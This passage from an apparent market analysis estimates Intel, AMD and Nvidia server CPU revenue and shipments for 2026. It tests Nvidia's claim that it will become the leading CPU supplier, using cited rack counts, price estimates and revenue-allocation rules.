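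AMD is also short of supply, although less obviously. Su said that demand exceeded what AMD could deliver, according to Arab 48's *مبيعات مراكز البيانات تقفز 97% وتدفع نمو إيرادات "إيه إم دي"* (2026). The company is trying to secure more wafers, packaging and memory. Dominic Daninger of Nor-Tech, a small American system builder that uses chips from all three companies, found AMD's server processors easy enough to get but had trouble getting memory, particularly 32 GB modules. Servers can't ship without memory, so this shortage can delay CPU sales even when CPUs are available.

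The weak PC market does give AMD one advantage. Su said that parts of the supply chain serve both PC and data center processors and that AMD can move some supply between them, Arab 48 reported. Falling PC demand gives AMD good reason to shift supply to data center processors.

Higher prices may explain part of the growth in both companies' sales, but neither company's results separate price from volume. Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026) reports that the operating margin of Intel's data center segment, the share of revenue left after operating costs, rose from 23.4% to 41.5% in a year. Revenue rose 78%, while the costs implied by those margins rose only about 36%. It would be hard for Intel to achieve that by selling 78% more of the same chips at the same price. Higher prices or a shift to more expensive models probably contributed, and a severe shortage lets a seller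 do both. Intel also reported cheaper wafers, and research costs don't rise with every chip sold, so some of the improvement has other causes.

In a ranking by revenue, higher prices at Intel raise the amount Nvidia has to beat, just as higher shipments do.

### Server CPU revenue over Nvidia's fiscal year

Intel's and AMD's financial years run from 28 December 2025 to 26 December 2026. Nvidia's fiscal 2027 starts 29 days later and ends 36 days later. Intel and AMD are growing too, so their revenue would also be higher if it were measured over Nvidia's later dates.

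The estimates below use these inputs:

- **Intel, low case.** Server CPUs were 80% of the segment in 2025. Revenue from everything else in the segment doubles in 2026, and the fourth quarter comes in at the bottom of the range derived from guidance.
- **Intel, high case.** Server CPUs are 95% of the segment in both years, and the fourth quarter comes in at the top of the range.
- **AMD, low case.** Server CPUs are 46% of the segment for the first three quarters. Fourth-quarter CPU revenue only matches the third quarter's, so all the growth comes from other products.
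- **AMD, high case.** Server CPUs are 64% of the segment for the first three quarters, and CPU revenue grows 20% from the third quarter to the fourth.

To match Nvidia's dates, the calculation subtracts 29 days of sales at the first quarter's rate and adds 36 days at the fourth quarter's rate. It uses $5.0 billion for Intel's first-quarter segment revenue, which is slightly too low.

| Server CPU revenue | Low case | High case |
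|---|---|---|
| Intel, calendar 2026 | $19.3 billion | $25.7 billion |
| AMD, calendar 2026 | $13.6 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Intel, Nvidia's fiscal 2027 dates | $20.3 billion | $27.3 billion |
| AMD, Nvidia's fiscal 2027 dates | $14.3 billion | $21.4 billion |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2027 (its May figure) | Nearly $20 billion | Nearly $20 billion |

Over the same dates, the middle of Intel's estimated range is about $24 billion, a fifth more than Nvidia's figure. The low end is also above Nvidia's figure, but by too little to show which company is ahead. AMD is probably behind Nvidia and could pass it only near the top of AMD's range.

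Intel's low case is deliberately pessimistic. Intel reported that its custom chips had more than doubled in one quarter. The low case starts from a generous estimate of the size of everything in the segment except server CPUs, and applies that doubling to all of it for the whole year.

Nvidia's claim to lead is also harder to support because the estimates for Intel and AMD depend on each other. In the 2025 calculation, a smaller figure for Intel means more chips for AMD. Intel's low case therefore goes with AMD's 64% share, which gives AMD about $20 billion to $21 billion over the period Nvidia's target covers. The three companies would then be nearly tied. Intel and AMD could both be well below $20 billion only if Mercury's 2025 figures were too high, or if one of the two companies had a very bad end to the year.

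The AMD estimate could also be too low because Helios racks contain EPYC processors as well as GPUs, and AMD may count the whole rack as AI revenue. If so, these estimates leave out the EPYC processors in those racks, while Nvidia's $20 billion includes the CPUs sold with its GPUs. The effect should be small this year because AMD only began shipping Helios in volume in the third quarter.

### The error of comparing 2026 with 2025

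Nvidia's $20 billion forecast for this year is at least $4 billion more than Intel's estimated server CPU revenue in 2025 and roughly twice AMD's. But it is probably less than Intel's server CPU revenue for the period the forecast covers.

heise online made this comparison in May, although with more care than most. It predicted a "head-to-head race" on the basis of the 2025 segment figures, and pointed out that AMD's included accelerators and that both companies expected to grow. Tom's Hardware compared the $20 billion with a market of around $30 billion, which is where the "two-thirds" in its headline came from. The estimates here put Intel and AMD together at about $24 billion in 2025 and about $39 billion in calendar 2026, so the market that Nvidia said it would lead has grown by roughly 60% in a year.

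Kress's claim was still reasonable when she made it in May. The latest results then were for the first quarter, when Intel's segment had annualized revenue of a little over $20 billion. Server CPUs made up 80% to 95% of that, or $16 billion to $19 billion, so $20 billion would have put Nvidia first. The claim would hold only if Intel grew little or not at all, which was optimistic in a market that Nvidia itself described as expanding rapidly. But few people expected Intel to have its best data center growth in 15 years.

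Intel and AMD had both published second-quarter results by the time of Nvidia's August call. If Intel had merely repeated its second quarter for the rest of the year, its server CPU revenue would have been about $19 billion to $23 billion. Growth at Intel and AMD would be a simple explanation for Kress's weaker claim on that call, even if nothing had gone wrong with Nvidia's own sales.

### How much Intel and AMD must sell to keep Nvidia from first place

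To rank first, Nvidia needs more CPU revenue than any other company, but not more than its rivals combined. If its CPU revenue is $20 billion, a single rival with more than that over the same 53 weeks would keep it from ranking first.

That is about $4.9 billion of server CPU revenue per 13-week quarter. Intel's whole segment has been above this level all year. In the third quarter, its server CPUs alone probably brought in between $5.4 billion and $7.0 billion. AMD's brought in between $3.9 billion and $5.5 billion, so AMD may have reached that pace too, but it started the year much further behind.

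Intel's segment should bring in about $28 billion over Nvidia's fiscal year, so Intel passes $20 billion if server CPUs make up more than 71% of that. They very likely do, because the segment has few other large products. AMD's segment should bring in about $36 billion over the same period, so its server CPUs would need to make up more than 55%. They probably don't, because GPUs will account for so much of the fourth quarter's revenue.

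Nvidia could still come first with $20 billion if Intel's custom chips and other products bring in more than $8 billion over the period, or if Intel's factories perform much worse over the winter than Intel expects. Otherwise Nvidia has to beat its May figure. It would need about $24 billion to pass the middle of Intel's range, and more than $27 billion to lead in the high case as well.

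## Ways to measure who leads the CPU market

Kress said Nvidia was on course to become "the world-leading CPU supplier" just after giving a revenue figure, so she presumably meant first by revenue. That measure also suits Nvidia best. With $20 billion, it would probably rank second by server CPU revenue. It would rank third by number of server chips, and third by revenue if PC processors are included.

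### Revenue or units

Counting chips treats all server CPUs as equal, although their prices vary widely. FactSet (2026) puts low-end to mid-range models at $500 to $3,000 and Intel's and AMD's flagships at list prices of $13,000 to $14,000. Revenue is therefore a better guide to the size of a business, but Nvidia's CPU revenue, unlike its unit count, depends partly on how it divides up the price of a rack.

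The two measures give very different results because Nvidia's CPUs are so expensive. Mercury's 2025 figures in Tom's Hardware cover nearly 20 million EPYC and Xeon processors. Mercury's share data, reported in CRN's *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*, imply that AMD's share of these two lines was about 37% in mid-2025. The first two rows of this table apply that share to the whole year.

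| | Units | Average price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon, 2025 | 12.6 million | $1,125 | $14.2 billion |
| AMD EPYC, 2025 | 7.4 million | $1,325 | $9.8 billion |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2027 target | 4 million | $5,000 | $20 billion |

Nvidia's row uses a leaked Morgan Stanley estimate of the price per Vera. That price may include memory, which Intel's and AMD's prices do not. On these figures, Nvidia would earn more than Intel did in 2025 from about a third as many chips.

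The table gives AMD 41% of the two companies' revenue, close to Mercury's estimates of 39.5% for the third quarter of 2025 and 41.3% for the fourth, reported in HotHardware's *AMD Surges To 36% Desktop CPU Share*. It also suggests that server CPUs made up roughly 85% of Intel's data center segment, toward the lower end of the 80% to 95% assumed so far.

#### The ranking by revenue

Mercury's revenue shares also help narrow the estimates for this year. AMD's share reached a record 46.2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*. By the third quarter it was probably about 43%, assuming AMD's server revenue doubled from a year earlier and Intel's rose about 75%.

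Intel's and AMD's results point to combined server CPU revenue of about $42 billion over Nvidia's fiscal year. This total is firmer than the estimate for either company, because a low figure for one goes with a high figure for the other. If AMD's share is between 43% and 46%, the ranking is:

1. Intel, with about $23 billion to $24 billion
2. Nvidia, with nearly $20 billion if it meets its target
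3. AMD, with about $18 billion to $19 billion

FactSet's estimate, made before AMD's strong third quarter, is a little lower. It put AMD's CPU revenue at $28.5 billion in 2027, up 70%, which implies about $17 billion in calendar 2026. Nvidia's lead over AMD is small enough that missing its target by a modest amount would put Nvidia third.

#### The ranking by units

Nvidia is a distant third by units shipped. The research firm TrendForce expects Intel to ship about 50% of the world's server CPUs in 2026, AMD 27% and Nvidia about 12%, as ServerNews' *TrendForce* (2026) reported.

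Intel may ship more server CPUs in three months than Nvidia does in a year. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* reports that Jon Peddie Research, another firm that tracks chip sales, counted 8.13 million x86 server CPUs in the third quarter. Mercury gave Intel 64.5% of the units, which would be about 5.2 million chips. This figure is rough because the two firms define the market differently, as TechRadar's *Intel claims CPU top spot for the first time* warns.

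Intel has a large lead in units, but its revenue has grown much faster than its shipments. Mercury found that x86 server shipments rose by about 20% in the year to the third quarter, while Intel's share fell from 72.2% to 64.5%. Intel's shipments therefore grew by only about 7%, and AMD's by about 53%. Intel's data center revenue rose 78% over the same period, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices and more expensive models. FactSet reports a similar pattern for Intel's second quarter, when it sold 9% more server chips and average prices rose 48%.

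TrendForce expects total server CPU shipments to grow 40% in 2027 and Nvidia's share to stay at about 12%, so Nvidia's shipments would also grow by about 40%. Kress expects Nvidia's CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, which covers nearly the same period. Either TrendForce's forecast for Nvidia is too low, or Nvidia expects its revenue per CPU to rise by more than 40%.

### Which market-share figures include Nvidia

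Mercury's most widely quoted shares compare only Intel and AMD in x86 processors. The two shares always add up to 100%, so Nvidia's Vera sales, however large, don't count toward them.

Even between Intel and AMD, server share depends on which chips count as server CPUs. Intel includes processors for networking and storage equipment in its data center business, while AMD counts similar chips elsewhere, according to CRN. Mercury therefore also compares EPYC with Intel's main Xeon line alone. AMD had 46.8% of units in the third quarter in that comparison, versus 35.5% with the broader count.

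Mercury's separate estimate for Arm does include Nvidia. Arm chips made up 13.2% of server CPU shipments in the first quarter of 2026, according to Techzine's *AMD gains ground in servers thanks to AI boom*, and their shipments had nearly doubled in a year, largely because of the Grace CPUs in Blackwell racks. The estimate covers every maker of Arm server chips, so Nvidia's own share was lower. TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record* notes that Mercury says its Arm figures carry some uncertainty.

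The research firm IDC includes Nvidia's CPUs too, but it measures revenue from whole servers. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) puts revenue from servers without x86 processors at $74.4 billion, or 44.8% of the market. Most of the money spent on an AI server pays for parts other than the CPU, so this share doesn't mean that Arm CPUs have nearly caught up with x86. The average server with GPUs cost about $170,200, compared with about $13,000 for one without accelerators.

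IDC counts the full price of an NVL72 rack as non-x86 revenue because the rack contains Nvidia's Arm-based Grace or Vera CPUs. Shilov (2026), in *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*, accordingly credited Arm's gains to GPU clusters and other high-end AI systems. The full price of Nvidia's smaller DGX Rubin NVL8, including its Rubin GPUs, counts as x86 revenue because the system has Intel CPUs. IDC lists server makers such as Dell and Supermicro by name, but not Nvidia.

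Nvidia comes first in Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center IT Semiconductor and Component Revenue Increased 116 Percent* (2026), which ranks suppliers of data center components in the first quarter. The ranking covers more than CPUs, since the next two suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix, make memory. Dell'Oro's previous quarterly release, *AI Infrastructure Expansion Drives Data Center IT Component Market Growth* (2026), attributes Nvidia's position to the Blackwell platform, including its GPUs, CPUs and network cards.

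| Newest figures | What they measure | Do they include Nvidia's CPUs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, third quarter of 2026 | x86 server CPU units | No | Intel 64.5%, AMD 35.5% |
| Mercury, first quarter of 2026 | x86 server CPU revenue | No | Intel 53.8%, AMD 46.2% |
| Mercury, first quarter of 2026 | Arm's share of server CPU units | Yes, with all other Arm chips | 13.2% |
| TrendForce, forecast for 2026 | All server CPU units | Yes, separately | Intel 50%, AMD 27%, Nvidia 12% |
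| Stolarski and colleagues, second quarter of 2026 | Revenue from whole servers | Yes, with GPUs and everything else | Non-x86 44.8% |
| Dell'Oro Group, first quarter of 2026 | Revenue from all data center components | Yes, with GPUs and network cards | Nvidia first |

Only TrendForce's forecast compares Nvidia's CPUs directly with Intel's and AMD's, and that comparison is in units. None of these figures ranks the three companies by CPU revenue, the measure Kress used for her claim.

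### Server CPUs or all CPUs

Taken literally, "the world-leading CPU supplier" covers PC processors too, which makes the claim wrong. According to heise online, Intel's PC business brought in $32.2 billion in 2025, and its PC and server businesses together brought in $49.1 billion. Nvidia's $20 billion target is less than two-thirds of Intel's PC revenue alone.

The PC market is shrinking far too slowly to change this. Intel expects PC unit sales to fall about 12% in 2026 and another 10% in 2027, TechRadar reports. If Intel's PC revenue fell by 12% this year, it would still be about $28 billion. Higher prices are also making up for some of the lost volume.

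AMD would overtake Nvidia too. Its server CPUs should bring in about $18 billion to $19 billion over Nvidia's fiscal year, so it would need only about $2 billion more from PCs to pass Nvidia's $20 billion target. It earned $2.9 billion from PC processors in the third quarter alone, according to Asianet Newsable.

Measured by units shipped, Nvidia's share would be very small. Intel and AMD shipped almost 69 million PC and server processors in the third quarter. At that rate, 4 million Nvidia CPUs would equal about 1.5% of a year's x86 shipments. That comparison leaves out Arm-based PCs, which Mercury put at 14.4% of the PC market in the first quarter. Nvidia is only now entering the Arm-based PC market, with a chip called RTX Spark.

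Judging Nvidia on server CPUs is fairer, and Kress herself did so in August. GameStar observed after the May call that Nvidia was deliberately leaving the broad business and consumer markets to Intel and AMD.

Nvidia probably leads the market for server CPUs that work beside AI accelerators, but that is a much smaller claim than leading the whole CPU market. It had shipped 2.5 million Grace CPUs by May 2026, according to FactSet. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Center CPU Dominance Is Shifting To AMD And Arm*, an opinion article from 2025, estimated that data centers built from Nvidia's racks use 50 to 100 times as many Graces as x86 processors.

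### CPUs that cloud companies make for themselves

Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own Arm server CPUs, named Graviton, Axion and Cobalt. They use these chips in their own data centers and rent out the computing power, but they don't sell the chips.

When Amazon buys a Xeon, Intel records the sale. When Amazon uses its own Graviton chip instead, it pays to have the chip made and earns money from cloud customers, but no company records the sale of a server CPU. A revenue ranking therefore counts Graviton as zero, so it can show which company earns the most from selling CPUs but not whose CPUs do the most computing.

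TrendForce's unit forecast, which includes these chips, puts Amazon at 4% of server CPU shipments in 2026, Google at 3%, and the remaining suppliers, including Microsoft, at 4% combined. If Nvidia's 12% is 4 million chips, Amazon's share is about 1.3 million and Google's about 1 million. Semiconductor Engineering guessed that all the large cloud companies together made about 1 million in 2025, so either production is growing quickly or one of the estimates is very inaccurate.

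Putting a price on the chips would not change who comes first. Amazon's chips would be worth less than $7 billion even at $5,000 each, and under $2 billion at the average 2025 price of an EPYC.

In April, Amazon disclosed a much larger figure, saying its custom chip business had passed an annual rate of $20 billion, which happens to be close to Nvidia's figure. However, that business also includes Trainium, its AI accelerator, and Nitro, its networking chips, and Amazon doesn't say how much comes from Graviton.

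Arm says its technology has passed 50% of the hyperscale cloud market, a far bigger share than these estimates suggest (Wang, 2026, *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud*). That figure covers only the largest cloud companies and includes Nvidia's Grace as well as chips those companies designed themselves. FactSet cites estimates that put Arm's share of the whole data center market below 25%. Arm has mostly licensed its technology to chip designers, so its share doesn't belong to a single supplier.

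In-house chips could still affect the ranking by reducing what Intel and AMD sell. Counterpoint Research's *Arm-based CPUs to Capture 90% of AI ASIC Server CPU Market* (2026) describes cloud companies replacing x86 processors with their own Arm designs in servers built around custom AI chips. Each time Google uses an Axion instead of buying a Xeon, Intel loses a sale and Nvidia needs slightly less revenue to come first. The same trend limits Nvidia's sales of standalone Veras, because the companies best prepared to run their software on Arm can also make their own CPUs. TrendForce expects Google and Amazon together to make up 11% of shipments in 2027, almost as much as Nvidia.

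### The claim that Nvidia would take two-thirds of the market

After the May call, a Tom's Hardware headline attributed to an analyst the claim that Nvidia was poised to "capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU market". None of the quoted remarks from the analyst, McCarron, mention two-thirds. Tom's Hardware got the fraction by dividing $20 billion by $30 billion. McCarron said that Nvidia could deliver 4 million CPUs and that reaching $20 billion would depend on demand and on how the company allocated revenue.

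The division is correct, but the result is a comparison of size rather than a market share. If Nvidia sells $20 billion of CPUs and Intel and AMD sell $30 billion, Nvidia has 40% of the combined $50 billion. To capture two-thirds of a $30 billion market, it would have to take $20 billion of sales away from Intel and AMD and leave them with $10 billion. (Strictly, Nvidia's share of the x86 market is zero, because Grace and Vera use Arm.)

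Intel and AMD are growing. With their combined revenue at about $42 billion over Nvidia's fiscal year, Nvidia's $20 billion would be about 32% of the three companies' total. The $200 billion market Nvidia cited is probably years away. FactSet describes it as a long-term figure and says that, according to company announcements, the server CPU market will exceed $200 billion only in 2030.

Most of the CPUs in Nvidia's GPU systems don't replace an Intel or AMD chip, so the headline's assumption that every Nvidia CPU sale is a lost sale for those companies is also wrong. McCarron said Nvidia was already on track to ship close to 4 million CPUs in these systems. TrendForce says AI servers today mostly have one CPU for every eight GPUs or other accelerators, while Nvidia's racks have one for every two. At the usual ratio, 72 GPUs would need nine x86 processors rather than 36 Nvidia ones. Those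 4 million CPUs would then replace about 1 million x86 chips, or roughly 3% of a year's x86 server shipments at the third quarter's rate. If x86 systems used one CPU for every four GPUs, the figure would be about 2 million chips.

Intel and AMD lose some business to attached CPUs, but much less than Nvidia gains. A standalone Vera competes with them more directly, though they still lose little revenue this year if they can sell every chip they make to other customers.

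## Estimating sales of CPUs built into GPU systems

Nvidia doesn't publish how many attached CPUs it sells. Nearly all of them go into systems with one CPU for every two GPUs, though, which gives a simple formula:

**Attached CPU revenue = GPUs shipped in Grace and Vera systems ÷ 2 × revenue credited to each CPU**

If Nvidia credits $5,000 to each of the 36 CPUs in an NVL72 rack, every rack adds $180,000 to its CPU revenue.

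Outsiders have to estimate both the number of GPUs and the price. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down sales by chip, so Epoch AI, a research group, works out GPU shipments by dividing the company's revenue among its chips and using estimated prices. The margin of error is wide even for old products. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives a figure of about 148,000 units for one Nvidia GPU in early 2022, with a 90% range of 113,000 to 191,000.

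### Which GPUs to count

The word "GPU" can mean a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or a package, which is the finished part that goes on the board. Each Blackwell or Rubin package in these racks contains two large dies, and Nvidia has counted GPUs both ways. It announced the Vera Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, after the number of dies, and later went back to the name NVL72, after the number of packages, which had not changed.

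The formula estimates the number of CPUs by halving the number of GPU packages, each of which contains two GPU dies. A rack with 144 dies has 72 packages and 36 CPUs, so halving the die count would double the estimate. In October 2025, Huang forecast 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, counting each package as two GPUs. That is 10 million packages and at most 5 million CPUs.

A GPU total can also include systems that have no Nvidia CPU. The eight-GPU NVL8 uses Intel processors, and many GPUs on plug-in cards go into ordinary x86 servers. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects NVL72 systems to make up 42% of high-end AI servers in 2026, up from 24% in 2025, according to UDN's *今年全球AI伺服器出貨將破250萬台 GB300、Neo Cloud、OEM為關鍵*. It expects servers with GPUs of any kind to make up nearly 60%. So roughly three in ten GPU servers would not be NVL72 systems, and halving all of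 Nvidia's GPU shipments would give far too many CPUs.

Large GPU orders can be just as hard to convert into CPU sales. Kress said in August that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by the middle of fiscal 2029, and would also take Vera CPUs, some built into Rubin systems and some standalone. The order would include 1 million built-in CPUs at one Vera for every two GPUs, but she didn't say how many of the GPUs would come with a Vera. Amazon will also receive most of the GPUs after fiscal 2027.

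### How many CPUs Nvidia ships

Rack counts avoid both problems, because every NVL72 has 36 Nvidia CPUs. Morgan Stanley estimated in early 2026 that manufacturers had shipped about 29,000 Grace Blackwell racks in 2025 and would ship 70,000 to 80,000 in 2026, according to UDN's *大摩看好 GB200/300 NVL72 機櫃2月出貨量 按讚三台廠*. Shipping 80,000 racks would mean about 2.9 million CPUs. Output in February was about 6,500 racks, a pace of 78,000 a year.

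Morgan Stanley warned that deliveries to customers might be slightly lower than its figure, because for one manufacturer, Wistron, it had counted trays of processors as the equivalent number of racks. This barely affects a count of CPUs, since the trays already contain them. Nvidia may also book the revenue before a rack is finished, if it sells its chips to the manufacturer rather than the final customer.

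Other estimates are lower. DIGITIMES expects shipments of 2.37 million high-end AI servers in 2026, and about 1 million of these, or 42%, would be NVL72 servers. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, a tray in a Vera Rubin rack holds four GPUs and two CPUs, so a 72-GPU rack needs 18 trays. If DIGITIMES counts each tray as a server, its forecast comes to about 55,000 racks and 2 million CPUs.

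TrendForce's forecast for 2027 implies a similar number of racks. UDN's *TrendForce：輝達AI機櫃世代交替 2027年NVL72產值突破7100億美元* reports that the firm expects NVL72 racks to be worth more than $710 billion in 2027, up 214% from 2026, which implies a 2026 value of about $226 billion. Most of the racks in 2026 are GB300s, the newest Grace Blackwell model. Morgan Stanley puts the price of each at about $4 million, while Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, which draws on purchase orders from August 2026, puts it at about $5 million. Dividing $226 billion by those prices gives 45,000 to 57,000 racks.

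McCarron's estimate of nearly 4 million CPUs in fiscal 2027 is much higher. His count includes GB300 systems, which contain Grace CPUs, and most of the 4 million would be Graces. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article that quoted him wrongly calls them all Veras.

| | Period | NVL72 racks | CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES | Calendar 2026 | About 55,000 | 2.0 million |
| TrendForce | Calendar 2026 | 45,000 to 57,000 | 1.6 million to 2.0 million |
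| Brokerage estimate from 2025 | Calendar 2026 | Up to 60,000 | Up to 2.2 million |
| Morgan Stanley | Calendar 2026 | 70,000 to 80,000 | 2.5 million to 2.9 million |
| McCarron | Fiscal 2027 | About 111,000 | Nearly 4 million |

(The 2025 estimate comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest AI GPU Systems Expected To Grow Shipments By 300%*. The last row converts McCarron's CPUs into racks.)

Timing explains some of the gap. Nvidia's fiscal year ends after the calendar year does, so it includes a later period with higher shipments. Morgan Stanley also made its forecast before Nvidia twice beat its revenue guidance, and McCarron may be counting chips when Nvidia ships them, weeks before they appear in a finished rack.

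Nvidia's revenue gives a rough upper limit on the number of CPUs it sells in GPU systems. Its data center sales should come to about $393 billion this fiscal year, if they stay at 93% of total revenue in the fourth quarter. Networking made up a fifth of data center sales in the first quarter, and if that share holds, computing would bring in about $314 billion. The GPUs in a GB300 rack cost about $2.5 million, according to Wccftech's account of the Morgan Stanley figures, and the CPUs add perhaps $0.1 million. If all the computing revenue came from GB300 racks, Nvidia would sell about 121,000 of them, with 4.3 million CPUs. But Rubin racks cost much more for the same number of CPUs, and some of the revenue comes from x86 systems, so four million is about the most Nvidia could sell, and the real number is probably closer to 3 million.

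### The $5,000 price

The best-known price estimate for an attached CPU is attributed to Morgan Stanley. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*, the bank estimated that Nvidia would charge hyperscalers $55,000 per Rubin GPU and $5,000 per Vera CPU in an NVL72 rack. The rack would cost about $7.8 million, so the CPUs would account for 2.3% of the price. Some reports present the same figures as a bill of materials, a list of what the parts cost. The two descriptions are compatible because Nvidia's price is the cost to the company that buys the rack's parts.

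The investment firm Bernstein used the same prices in June. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reports them as $55,000 per Rubin and about $180,000 for the 36 Veras in a rack. Bernstein's figures may not be independent confirmation, because Morgan Stanley's were already public.

The $5,000 excludes memory, which Bernstein's breakdown lists separately at about $800,000 per rack for the CPUs, or $22,000 for each Vera. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives a similar estimate of $19,355. Tom's Hardware cites an older memory price of $8 per gigabyte, at which each Vera's 1.5 TB would cost about $12,000. On any of these estimates, the memory costs at least twice as much as the processor.

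Nvidia would earn nothing from that memory if a hyperscaler bought the modules itself. Wallstreetcn's *Not Just Memory, Nearly All Components Are Seeing Price Hikes* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that the rack would then cost about $6.7 million.

#### Four million CPUs at $5,000

Tom's Hardware divided the $20 billion target by a price of $5,000 per CPU, which gives four million CPUs, and asked McCarron whether Nvidia could deliver that many. His answer suggests that attached CPUs could bring in nearly all of the $20 billion, with standalone sales adding only a little. He described the target as "some moderate upside" to the shipments he already expected.

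The calculation is very sensitive to the price:

| CPUs shipped | At $2,000 each | At $3,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $4 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 3 million | $6 billion | $9 billion | $15 billion |
| 4 million | $8 billion | $12 billion | $20 billion |

The $5,000 estimate is for Vera, but most of the CPUs are Grace chips. If Nvidia attributes much less revenue to each Grace, sales of built-in CPUs will fall far short of $20 billion even if McCarron is right about the number of chips.

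### How a company divides one price among several products

A customer who orders a rack agrees to one total price, or to a list of prices that may not reflect what each part would cost alone. ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue, requires a company that combines separate products in one contract to divide the total price in proportion to their standalone selling prices. A product's standalone selling price is what the company would charge for it by itself. If the company never sells the product separately, it has to estimate this price, for example from competitors' prices or from its own costs plus a normal profit.

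Suppose Nvidia would charge $110,000 for two GPUs alone and $10,000 for a CPU alone, but sells the three together for $108,000. The separate prices add up to $120,000, and the CPU is one twelfth of that, so Nvidia would credit one twelfth of the $108,000, or $9,000, to the CPU and $99,000 to the GPUs. If it instead estimated that the CPU alone would sell for $5,000, it would credit only about $4,700 to the CPU. Nvidia's total revenue from the sale is $108,000 in both cases.

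Nvidia may have a reason to credit more revenue to Vera than it did to Grace. It sold few Graces alone, so it had few actual prices on which to base an estimate. Standalone Veras are now on sale, and if customers pay more than $5,000 for one without memory, that price could justify a higher figure for the Veras in Nvidia's racks.

However, the rule applies only to distinct products. Roughly, the customer must be able to benefit from each one separately, and the seller must not be combining them into a single product. Nvidia delivers Vera and Rubin on the same board, joined by a link that no other CPU has. SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 BoM + Power* treats the GPU, the CPU and its memory as parts of one module. Nvidia could reasonably account for the board as one product, in which case the standard doesn't require it to calculate CPU revenue. The $20 billion would then be an internal management figure,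 and Nvidia could choose how to calculate it.

Nvidia's annual reports say that when a contract covers several distinct products or services, the company divides the price among them in proportion to their standalone selling prices. The reports don't say how it divides a system's price between GPUs and CPUs. Tom's Hardware gives a second breakdown of Nvidia's third-quarter sales, with $106 billion from Compute & Networking and $9.8 billion from Graphics, but this doesn't isolate CPUs either. Compute & Networking includes data center CPUs along with the GPUs that make up most of that category's sales.

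### What Grace's revenue says about the price

In August, Kress reported more than $5 billion for Grace over 12 months. Dividing that figure by the number of Graces shipped in the same period gives an average price to compare with $5,000.

The 12 months ran from about August 2025 to July 2026, so the calculation has to combine parts of two calendar years. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 AI server shipments* reports about 1,000 racks in the first quarter of 2025 and 1,500 in April. If manufacturers shipped another 2,000 a month from May to July, about 20,500 of Morgan Stanley's 29,000 racks for 2025 remain for August to December. Seven-twelfths of its forecast for 2026 adds 41,000 to 47,000. The total is 61,000 to 67,000 racks. Splitting the DIGITIMES figures in the same way gives a lower count:

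| Shipment estimate | Graces shipped in the 12 months | Average revenue per Grace |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES | 1.7 million | About $3,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, low | 2.2 million | About $2,300 |
| Morgan Stanley, high | 2.4 million | About $2,100 |

Morgan Stanley's counts look more realistic than those from DIGITIMES. By its counts, about 2 million Graces went into racks between the start of 2025 and the end of April 2026. FactSet's total for the chip's whole life was 2.5 million by May, which leaves a plausible half a million for earlier systems and for Graces sold without GPUs. The DIGITIMES counts would leave more than a million.

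Nvidia's revenue per Grace chip is therefore between $2,000 and $3,000, probably nearer the bottom of that range. "Exceeding $5 billion" could mean $5.4 billion, which would raise the average by 8%. The average could also be lower, because Kress's figure covers every Grace Nvidia sold, while these counts cover only the ones in NVL72 racks. Neither correction brings the average close to $5,000. At that price, Grace revenue would have been between $8 billion and $12 billion, which Kress is very unlikely to have described as "exceeding $5 billion."

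The average also suggests that Nvidia leaves memory out of its CPU revenue. Each Grace in an NVL72 has about 470 GB of memory, which would cost nearly $3,800 at $8 per gigabyte. That alone is more than Nvidia seems to earn per CPU. Memory was cheaper in 2025, so this isn't proof, but a figure that included memory would probably have been well above $5 billion.

None of this shows that $5,000 is wrong for Vera, a much faster chip that Nvidia could reasonably value at twice as much. But that price applies only to Vera chips, and this year's systems still contain few of them.

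### Vera Rubin's first quarter

Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the third quarter. Converting that revenue into a number of CPUs requires knowing how much Nvidia earns from each rack, which is not the same as what the customer pays.

The simplest method divides $20 billion by Morgan Stanley's rack price of $7.8 million, which gives about 2,560 racks containing 92,000 Vera CPUs. At $5,000 each, the CPUs would be worth about $460 million.

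This count is probably too low. A hyperscaler pays the $7.8 million to the manufacturer that assembles the rack, and that price includes power supplies, cooling and other parts from other companies. If Nvidia earned money only from the GPUs and CPUs, its revenue per rack would be $4.14 million (72 GPUs at $55,000 plus 36 CPUs at $5,000), and the same $20 billion would represent nearly twice as many racks.

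However, Kress said in August that Nvidia could earn about $40 billion from each gigawatt of data center capacity built with Vera Rubin. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt has room for about 3,557 racks, so Nvidia would earn $11.2 million per rack. That is more than the rack itself costs, because Kress also counted separate accelerators from Nvidia's Groq line and the networks that connect racks. Sales of these additional products raise Nvidia's revenue without adding any attached CPUs.

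| Nvidia's revenue per rack | Racks in the third quarter | Veras | CPU revenue at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.14 million (GPUs and CPUs only) | 4,830 | 174,000 | $0.87 billion |
| $7.8 million (Morgan Stanley's rack price) | 2,560 | 92,000 | $0.46 billion |
| $11.2 million (everything Nvidia could sell with it) | 1,780 | 64,000 | $0.32 billion |

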